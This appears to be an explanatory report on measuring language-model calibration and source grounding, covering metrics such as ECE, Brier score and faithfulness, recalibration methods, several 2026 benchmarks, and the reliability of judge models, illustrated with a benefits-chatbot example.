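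| What the chatbot reports | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.0070 | 0.0081 | 0.1705 | 0.63 |
| Always 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.50 |
| 0.85, 0.70 or 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.1635 | 0.63 |

The original chatbot's three confidence levels carried some information about its errors, but its overconfidence offset nearly all of the benefit. Correcting the levels removes the overconfidence and keeps the information, whereas reporting 0.78 every time removes both.

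Uncertainty is by far the largest term, so Brier scores are hard to compare between systems with different accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.90 scores 0.09, much better than any chatbot in the table, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. This helps explain the 95.5% correlation between Brier score and accuracy that Ren and colleagues found. A fairer comparison uses the skill score, the percentage by which a system's Brier score improves on that of a reference forecast. If the reference is a constant confidence equal to the system's own accuracy, the skill score is 0.6% for the original chatbot and 4.7% for the corrected one.

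The Brier score is also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a drug causes a severe reaction in one patient in 1,000. A system that gives every patient the correct risk of 0.001 has a Brier score of 0.000999, and one that gives every patient a risk of zero has a score of 0.001000. This difference is too small to notice in a table of results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise a related concern that agents can take actions to which they assign a very low probability, and that standard calibration metrics will not detect the problem.

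### Discrimination and subgroups

AUROC, the measure of discrimination from the previous section, compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(confidence in a right answer > confidence in a wrong answer)

with ties counting as half. The chatbot's 780 right and 220 wrong answers make 171,600 pairs, and its AUROC is 0.63, not far above chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so it stays at 0.63 after the charity corrects them and would stay there if the chatbot divided every confidence by ten. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider it less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems too strong, because the order is all the charity needs if it only wants to send the least certain fifth of answers to an adviser. Calibration matters when the adviser or the user reads the confidence level itself.

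All these figures are averages over the test set, so they can hide errors that fall mostly on southern users. Suppose that 500 of the 600 answers at 0.95 went to northern users and 460 of those were right, while 100 went to southern users and only 50 were right. The total is still 510 out of 600, but the confidence was only three points too high for northern users and 45 points too high for southern ones. The charity should choose which groups to compare before it sees the results, and include enough questions from each. If the true accuracy for a group is 80%, the accuracy measured on 100 answers will usually be within about eight points of that. With 20 answers, the margin is more than 17 points.

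Breaking results down by task also helps show why the system is unsure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that standard metrics do not distinguish uncertainty about ambiguous questions, which more knowledge would not resolve, from uncertainty about questions with a definite answer that the model lacks. They suggest that the model abstain in the first case, and that its developer provide retrieval or more training in the second.

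### Bins and small samples

ECE can depend heavily on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin. For example, a model might give 100 answers with 0.99 confidence, of which 89 are right, and 100 with 0.81 confidence, of which 91 are right. If one bin covers everything from 0.8 to 1.0, its average confidence and its share of right answers are both 0.90, so ECE is zero. If the bins are half as wide, each group falls in its own bin, with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.10.

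Narrow bins, by contrast, can make ECE too high. A bin with few answers can show a gap by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, these gaps add up instead of canceling. Even a perfectly calibrated system therefore has an ECE above zero on average. If it gives every answer at 80% confidence, its average ECE will be about 0.10 on tests of ten answers, 0.03 on tests of 100 and 0.01 on tests of 1,000.

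Some evaluators use bins with equal numbers of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins but still requires choosing the number of bins. Others smooth the calibration curve instead of using bins. A report of ECE should at least give the number of bins, the number of answers, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated system with the same confidence levels would get by chance. The last figure is easy to simulate by randomly marking each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, computing ECE, and repeating this a thousand times.

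### Recalibration

If a system's confidence is wrong in a consistent way, a developer can correct it without retraining the model. The developer collects answers that people or software have graded, uses them to fit a rule that corrects the confidence, and applies the rule to new answers. The three common methods differ mainly in how flexible the rule is.

Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, T. A classifier gives each option a raw score z, and normally converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides the scores by T first:

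probability of option k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which lowers confidence in the favored option, while a T below 1 raises that confidence. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

A chatbot that writes a percentage gives no raw scores, but the charity can take the log-odds of the percentage, log(p/(1 − p)), and divide them by T. The T that best fits the 1,000 answers is about 1.64, which changes 0.95 to 0.86, 0.75 to 0.66 and 0.55 to 0.53. ECE falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. But the lowest confidence level, 0.55, was already too low, and the correction lowered it further, because dividing the log-odds by a T above 1 can only move confidence towards 50%.

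Platt scaling, which John Platt developed for an older kind of classifier, has two adjustable numbers:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × s + B)))

where s is the old score, here again the log-odds. B lets the rule shift all the scores up or down as well as squeeze them together. With A near 0.48 and B near 0.31, the three levels become 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 almost exactly. Real data seldom fit a formula so neatly.

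Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of steps that never goes down as the old confidence goes up, without assuming a formula. In this example, it assigns each level the share of answers that were right. If 75 of the 100 answers at 0.55 had been right, the lowest level would have been more accurate than the middle one, and the method would have merged the two and given both (75 + 210)/400 = 0.71. This flexibility helps when there is plenty of data, but with little data the steps follow the noise.

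The developer has to test the result on answers that were not used to fit the rule. The ECE of zero and the Brier score of 0.1635 in the worked example overstate how well the rule works, because they were computed on the same 1,000 answers used to fit it. A stated confidence of exactly 100% also causes a problem, because its log-odds are infinite and neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can lower it unless the developer first caps it at, say, 99%.

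None of the three methods can give a system discrimination that it lacks. A single rule for all users would leave the southern users' answers badly overconfident, because the rule uses only the number 0.95 and not the country. The charity could fit a separate rule for each country if it had enough answers from both. Any such rule can go out of date once the chatbot is in use.

### ConfidenceBench

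ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that the questions would not end up in training data. Fifty questions involve spatial reasoning, 50 involve exact arithmetic and 50 ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The last 50 are practically unknowable, such as the color of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times, with a confidence from 0 to 100. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

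The table shows selected results. The last column is the skill score described above, calculated from the published accuracy and Brier scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Improvement on constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 28% |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 35% |
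| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −48% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie on the Brier score, but for different reasons. Gemini got more answers right, while Claude's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence did this best of all in the table, but the volunteer got fewer answers right than either model. A smoothed version of ECE separates the two models more clearly than ordinary ECE does, with Claude at 0.059 and Gemini at 0.115.

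ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% each time. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The comparison is a little unfair, though, since a random guesser is right only 25% of the time and has less uncertainty in its score than a model that is right 67% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 falls on the wrong side of the baseline, but its confidence was still more useful than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has no such excuse. Nearly all of its confidence levels were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it would have scored much better by reporting 55% for everything.

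Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they tended to report 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

The small number of questions makes the ranking less reliable. On 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was spread evenly over the benchmark's ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone, and somewhat less if its confidence were bunched together. The best models are at about that level, so their ECE scores cannot show which is better calibrated, or whether any of them is miscalibrated. Running the test three times does not solve this, because the questions were the same each time. Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344, however, is far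 too large to be due to chance.

How refusals are counted also affects the scores. The researchers counted each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse hard questions. In most refusals, the model declined to reproduce text from a copyrighted book, which has little to do with uncertainty. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time.

The models in the study are no longer the strongest. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in a general ranking, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Newer models may well be better calibrated, but Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the study, did worse than both older Gemini models.

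### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The researchers preregistered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose flattering analyses afterwards. The models were overconfident on average. They reported 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

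The average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy, and when judging whether a given answer was true or a hallucination. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

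These question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies little else. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, and guesses the age at which they will die. It then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from US government life tables. For a guess of age k and a margin of r years, it is

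Σ (chance of living to age i) × (chance of dying at age i, having reached it)

where i runs from k − r to k + r, and the chance of living to age i takes into account the age the person has already reached. This design avoids a problem with ordinary tests, in which each question comes out simply right or wrong and only a large group of answers reveals a probability. Here the evaluator knows the probability for each answer.

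With a margin of one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. A test with one hard (one-year) question for every two easy (20-year) ones would give an average confidence of 65.1% and an average accuracy of 64.5%, and a developer who looked only at those averages would think the models were almost perfectly calibrated. ECE would reveal the miscalibration, because the hard and easy answers have different confidence levels and fall into different bins.

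The result also shows why a recalibration rule may not transfer from one task to another. The benefits chatbot needed a temperature above 1 to pull its confidence towards 50%. On the LifeEval averages, the same rule would make both errors worse, because the models' confidence needed to move further below 50% on the hard questions and further above it on the easy ones.

Models that reason before answering did much better than ordinary chat models:

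| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (the most possible is 56.8%) | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence levels that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The two groups' guesses were about equally good, so nearly all of the difference is in the confidence. The worst case was Claude Haiku 3, which averaged 79.8% confidence and a score of 53.0%. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point by which the questions became harder, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

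LifeEval is an unusual task, and some models may have seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which cut the law school set from 230 questions to 86 and may have changed how hard it was. They left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. These were too few to affect the main result, but a user would probably have found some of them helpful.

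The ECE figures from this study and ConfidenceBench are not comparable, because Michael and colleagues used different questions and 11 bins, one of them reserved for confidence of exactly 100%. A requirement that set a maximum ECE of 0.05 without naming the test would mean very little.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The best-known recent figures on whether models know their limits come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The current version has 3,000 questions, and a judge model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. The firm then reports a hallucination rate:

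hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part, when it fails to answer correctly. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. In December 2026, the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting with the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model must have given wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, give or take a few points for rounding, although only about one in eight of its answers was wrong.

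Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates on the same page, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. In the results for an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%. Small models know few facts, but even a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero.

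A model can even lower its hallucination rate by withholding correct answers. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, it gets 700 right and 180 wrong and abstains on 120. Its hallucination rate is 180/300, or 60%. If it now abstains on 300 of the questions it got right, the rate falls to 180/600, or 30%, though it still makes the same 180 false statements. Its net score, however, would fall from 52 to 22. The firm's overall ranking also gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

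The hallucination rate therefore measures only part of a model's abstention behavior. It does not measure calibration, because the test does not compare the model's stated confidence with its results. A model with a rate of 57% could have warned users by giving each wrong guess only 10% confidence, while a model with a rate of 4% could have been certain of every mistake. The rate is still useful when users will see answers without stated confidence, as long as accuracy is reported with it.

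The hallucination rates that developers publish need the same scrutiny. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had changed to 2% by the evening of the launch, while the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. A buyer who had written 4.2% into a contract would have needed to know the test, the version and the date to interpret the figure.

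### What developers report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in any of nine recent model reports, which covered both open-weight and commercial models. Besides the three named earlier, they checked the reports for DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They call the review an illustration, not a complete survey, and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The review dates from around May 2026, so it doesn't show whether the system cards for later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, report calibration.

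Adding calibration to these reports would take little extra work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most of the benchmarks they include already mark each answer right or wrong, so a developer would only need to record the model's confidence in each answer as well. The two researchers want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and want reviewers of research papers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method.

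Some evaluations already collect confidence scores that could be used to measure calibration. The official prompt for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Artificial Analysis uses this prompt and marks every answer, but the results it describes are the share of correct answers overall and in each half of the test.

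Buyers can also test models themselves. ConfidenceBench used only 600 queries per model, through the commercial access any customer has. A test of 1,000 questions about housing benefit, drawn from both sides of the border, would be more informative for the charity than any published score, though someone who knows the rules would have to write the answers.

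## Measuring whether answers are supported by their sources

An evaluator can test source grounding without knowing the right answers, because the test compares an answer only with the documents the model received. The test usually produces a faithfulness score, which is the share of the answer's claims that those documents support.

### Splitting an answer into claims

The evaluator splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the context. Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, use a formula adapted from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems:

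faithfulness = claims the context supports / all claims in the answer

A second measure, coverage, starts from the context instead:

coverage = relevant facts the answer includes / all relevant facts in the context

Suppose someone asks the benefits chatbot how to claim housing benefit in the southern country. The leaflet contains five relevant facts: the savings limit is 6,000, applications go to the town hall, applicants need proof of rent, payments start the following month, and there are 30 days to appeal a refusal. The chatbot replies that the limit is 6,000, that the person should apply at the town hall with proof of rent, and that a decision takes two weeks. The leaflet supports the first three of these four claims but contains nothing about how long a decision takes.

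| Answer | Faithfulness | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply above | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.67 |
| "The savings limit is 6,000" | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.33 |
| All five facts, plus the two-week claim | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0.91 |

The combined score, F1, is 2 × faithfulness × coverage / (faithfulness + coverage), and it is high only if both are high. The one-line reply has perfect faithfulness, but it would not tell the person how to apply.

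Coverage is harder to measure than faithfulness because someone has to list the relevant facts first, and the list depends on the question. If the person had asked only about the savings limit, the one-line reply would have been complete.

Faithfulness scores also depend on choices that evaluators may not report. One is how to divide an answer into claims. If "apply at the town hall with proof of rent" counts as one claim, the first reply scores 2/3 instead of 3/4. Another is whether to average over answers or over claims. If one answer has three claims, all supported, and another has twenty, half of them supported, the average per answer is 0.75, but only 13 of the 23 claims (0.57) are supported. A third is how to score claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts, such as the two-week wait. The formula above counts them against the answer, while a tool that counts only contradictions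 would give the first reply a perfect score.

People can check answers against their sources, but this is slow, so most evaluators use software. One option is an entailment classifier, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, used one with under a billion parameters to test a research assistant that answers from a laboratory's own collection of papers. They ran the classifier on their own machines because their system is designed to avoid sending questions and answers off-site, as an outside judge would have required. They first tested it on 120 responses in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Its AUROC was 0.950 for question answering but just above 0.70 for the two other tasks, summarization and writing up structured data, so a classifier that works for a chatbot may do much worse on a tool that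 summarizes case notes.

The other option is a judge model, which can follow more detailed instructions but costs more to run.

### How a live filter works

The same comparison can run on every answer before a user sees it. The contextual grounding filter in Amazon Bedrock gives each response one score for grounding in the source text and another for relevance to the user's question. The developer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99. If both minimums are 0.7, a response that scores 0.82 for grounding and 0.64 for relevance fails, and the user gets a standard message instead. The developer can also have the filter report low scores without blocking anything, which is a sensible way to start.

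AWS does not define the grounding score as the share of supported claims or as the probability that the answer is grounded, so a threshold of 0.7 should not be read as either. Its practical meaning depends on the application and even on the settings. Bedrock's check has two versions. Classic lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and polite phrases, while Standard allows for reasoning and conversation. The same response can score differently in each, and AWS advises developers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching. Updating the filter's settings without specifying the version resets it to Classic, so a developer could also switch by accident.

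Several other details affect what gets through:

- The filter splits long responses into chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is.
- If the application displays the response as the model writes it, the user may read an irrelevant answer before the filter marks it.
- When the application supplies several sources, the filter evaluates them together.

The last of these matters for the charity. If its software supplied both countries' leaflets, the combined source would include the northern limit of 10,000, and the filter could pass an answer that gave this limit to a southern user.

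### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known public benchmark of source grounding. It tests whether long answers are supported by a document in the prompt (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each example has a document, a request that can be answered from it, and an instruction to use no other source. The requests include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 1,719 examples covering fields such as medicine, law and finance, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Google DeepMind published 860 examples and kept 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

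In the first version, three judge models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the responses. Using judges from three companies limits the effect of any judge that favors its own company's models. The judges first ruled out responses that did not properly address the request, which stops a model from scoring well with a single sentence that is easy to support but unhelpful. They then judged whether the remaining responses were grounded. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first published results with 83.6%.

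FACTS scores each response as a whole, so that figure is not a faithfulness score as defined above. If a model wrote ten claims per answer and each independently had a 95% chance of being supported, its average faithfulness would be 0.95, but only 60% of its answers would be fully supported.

The second version uses the same prompts but new judges (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025), so a change in score between versions may come from the judges. The researchers chose the new judges by testing them on 320 private cases. The same verdict was correct in about four-fifths of them, so a judge that always gave that verdict would have been right about 80% of the time. It therefore helps that the researchers also report a score that gives the two verdicts equal weight.

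FACTS Grounding is now one part of a larger suite that also tests visual understanding, knowledge from training and web search. A buyer interested in grounding therefore needs the separate grounding score rather than the overall FACTS score. That grounding score only covers cases where the document contains the answer. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, among the strongest models at the time, were far from perfect on the full suite.

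### High scores for poor answers

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers to 250 biomedical questions across five methods of retrieving passages and a run with no passages. It scored the answers with DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit.

| Condition | Faithfulness | Relevance of the answer |
|---|---|---|
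| Five retrieval methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

In Bal and Puhan's results, the system with no sources had the highest faithfulness score. DeepEval measures faithfulness by checking whether the answer conflicts with the retrieved text, and this system had no retrieved text to conflict with. Bal and Puhan explain this in a note, but someone who saw only the faithfulness column would choose the one system that had no grounding.

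Faithfulness scores also barely changed with the quality of retrieval. Relevance scores for the retrieved passages ranged from 0.671 for the worst method to 0.852 for the best, but the faithfulness scores of those two methods differed by only 0.005. The same model wrote and judged all the answers, which may have inflated the scores.

Stricter scoring rules would prevent the worst of these problems. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation library in which unsupported claims fail even if nothing contradicts them. When the evidence needed for a measurement is missing, the library gives no score and reports how many cases it left out, so the system with no passages would have had no faithfulness score.

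A system can also be faithful to the wrong passage. Ros and colleagues tested five small models on 200 questions about telecommunications documents in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The best of three retrieval models ranked the correct passage in its top three for only 28.5% of the questions. The most faithful model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.859 for faithfulness but 0.303 for factual correctness, which compares the answer with one written by an expert. The older Qwen3-8B scored lower for faithfulness (0.780) but higher for correctness (0.380). When retrieval is this poor, a model that follows its passages closely will often repeat something that does not answer the question.

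Arora and colleagues give the example of a bank, where an answer can be grounded in a document that is out of date or that the customer has no right to see. Their library compares the document's dates with the date of the decision, and its access rights with those of the user. These checks require accurate records about each document, but no judge model. For the charity, the most useful check would probably be whether the leaflet was still current on the day of the question.

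### When the most faithful model leaves out the most

The one-line reply about savings shows how a model could raise its faithfulness by saying very little. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, looked for this effect in explanations of Formula 1 racing strategy. Race data make it possible to list every fact that an explanation should include, such as the laps on which two drivers changed tires and who gained time. Six leading models wrote explanations in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and software compared each claim with the race data. These are some of the results for Portuguese:

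| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | Combined score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok 4.3 had the highest faithfulness score but the lowest combined score of the six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest faithfulness score but included far more of the relevant facts.

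Grok led in faithfulness by only 0.001, and its last place in the combined score means little because five of the six models scored between 0.608 and 0.648. In English, Grok covered 84% of the facts and had the best combined score of the six, although a content filter had blocked 71 of its English prompts. Its low coverage was specific to Portuguese, which matters to anyone who tests a product in English and releases it in another language. The comparison between Claude and the other models in Portuguese is much more reliable, because the gap in coverage is over 0.3.

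Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, but their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved.

Coverage works well here because the list of facts is complete. Most documents have no such list, and a long answer that includes everything may be worse for the reader. For a safety requirement, it may be better to list the few facts an answer must not omit, such as the maximum dose or the deadline for an appeal, and measure coverage of those.

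### What the judge can see

A judge can only check claims against the text it receives. Fischer and colleagues compared their full research assistant, which searches repeatedly and reads papers in full, with a simpler version that retrieves five documents once. At first, the full system scored only 0.010 to 0.023 higher on faithfulness, a negligible difference. The result was the same with two models and in three separate runs, so it looked reliable.

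The software that recorded the retrieved passages used an old list of search tools. It left out the passages from two newer stages, so the judge marked claims as unsupported when the model had read the evidence. With complete records, the difference was 0.258 for one model and 0.336 for the other. The repeated runs had not exposed the mistake because all of them shared it. A simple precaution is to search by hand for evidence supporting a few of the claims that the judge marked as unsupported.

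The corrected scores, 0.540 and 0.627, still look low for a system that answered 87% of the questions correctly. The classifier compared each claim with one passage at a time, so a claim that combined facts from two papers got no credit. Fischer and colleagues therefore treat their scores as minimums. The same problem could affect the benefits chatbot if one leaflet gave the savings limit and another explained which savings count.

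### Changing the judge

A comparison between two models can depend on which judge scores them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on three-part questions about subjects such as immigration and university admissions. The reference material covered only some parts of each question. A model handled a covered part correctly if it answered from the material and added nothing, and an uncovered part correctly if it made no claim about it.

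| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Both judges scored the same responses, but the stronger judge found many more unsupported additions in both models' answers, and Haiku's advantage disappeared. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own writing, but its answers also differed from Llama's in other ways, so the experiment cannot show whether it was. The first interval only just excluded zero, and a lead of 0.10 from 30 cases was weak evidence anyway. The change is still a useful warning because published comparisons often rely on a single judge.

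Mohammadi also scored 20 responses with RAGAS. All of them scored below the maximum of 1, including five that he had judged free of unsupported claims. Treating any score below 1 as a sign of a problem therefore flags all 20 responses and matches his judgment on 15. The scores were low partly because RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, since the reference material contains no such statement. It also gave lower scores for advice and for sums that the model had worked out from figures in the material.

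This scoring can encourage developers to remove statements that information is missing. Suppose the chatbot gives three supported facts and adds that it has no information about appeals. Its faithfulness score is 3/4. Removing that last statement raises the score to 1, but the user no longer learns about the gap. Mohammadi does not call this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context. But an evaluator who wants the system to disclose gaps should exclude such statements from the count or score them separately.

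### Bringing judges closer to people

To find out whether a judge is good enough, evaluators compare its verdicts with those of people. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. If 95% of answers are grounded, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time but catches no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

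It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0.

Agreement between a human labeller and the judge depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. When Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, he agreed with the judge on 28 of them (κ = 0.89). He then added a category for correct answers with an unsupported claim attached, and on a new sample they agreed on only 18 of 30 (κ = 0.45). Five of the 12 disagreements turned out to be his own mistakes. After he clarified the rules, agreement on a third sample was 20 of 30 with the original judge and 22 of 30 with the stronger one. These samples are small and have a single labeller, but the pattern is plausible, because deciding whether "many job sites prohibit bots" supports a flat "no" is much harder than seeing whether an answer exists.

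In a larger study, *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) built a judge for models that answer questions about music, speech and other sounds. Seven researchers labelled 1,000 responses as grounded or hallucinated, and the team then added components to the judge one at a time to see which improved it. A written rubric for each question, stating which answers count as grounded and which as hallucinated, helped most. Examples labelled by people and a clearer prompt also helped, but letting the judge search the web made almost no difference.

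The finished judge agreed with people on 90.1% of responses (κ = 0.797). Agreement between people was 4.2 percentage points higher. With the weakest of three versions of the rubrics, the judge's agreement with people was 86.4% (κ = 0.722), so the wording had a modest effect. The team refined the rubrics and the prompt by studying disagreements on the labelled responses, so agreement on new responses may be lower. The judge also read written descriptions of the sounds instead of hearing them, and a description can omit something audible.

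The charity could write similar rubrics for its most important questions. For the savings limit, a rubric might count an answer as hallucinated if it gives any figure other than 6,000, and as grounded if it gives 6,000 or states that the system cannot tell. Someone would have to update the rubric whenever the limit changed. An evaluator could also use the human labels later to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its reported rates.

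Some checks require almost no judgment. Fischer and colleagues ran their system with three models, asked each about 100 papers that do not exist, and used software to look for citations to papers in the local collection. The software found no invented citations in 300 attempts. But 13 of one model's 100 correct refusals also cited a real paper, and the software could not distinguish a citation given as related reading from one given as the answer. Software can confirm that a source exists much more easily than it can confirm that the source supports the claim.

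### When the context does not contain the answer

Retrieval often fails to find what the user needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) calls the resulting context insufficient and reports that models often answer from it when they should abstain. The paper labels context as either sufficient or insufficient, so a document that covers half of a question counts as insufficient.

Mohammadi studied those partial cases. When the prompt only supplied the reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Some of the material made it easy to draw a wrong conclusion. One text stated that a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the surcharge pays for. Nothing in the text supports the natural conclusion that healthcare is then free for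 the whole family.

A short instruction to answer only from the material, and to admit when it did not cover something, changed the results dramatically:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about missing parts, no instruction | 71% | 90% |
| Claims about missing parts, with instruction | 0% | 6% |
| Failure to answer covered parts, with instruction | 0% | 7% |

The high rates without the instruction therefore show how the models behave by default, and are only weak evidence of what they can do. Llama improved but also began to withhold some answers that were in the material. The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, where the material said that most university programs require a test score of 6.5, a model stated 6.5 as the score needed. The original judge found such additions in 2% and 8% of the covered parts, but the stronger judge found them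 in 17% and 19%.

Fischer and colleagues found that retrieved text made two Qwen models less willing to answer, contrary to what these figures might suggest. They asked the models 199 multiple-choice biology questions, first with no documents, then with five retrieved documents, and finally with the full research assistant.

| Model and system | Abstained | Right, of all questions | Right, of questions answered |
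|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, no documents | 22.6% | 33.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.6, five documents | 74.9% | 12.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6, full system | 6.5% | 86.9% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8, no documents | 4.0% | 38.7% | 40.3% |
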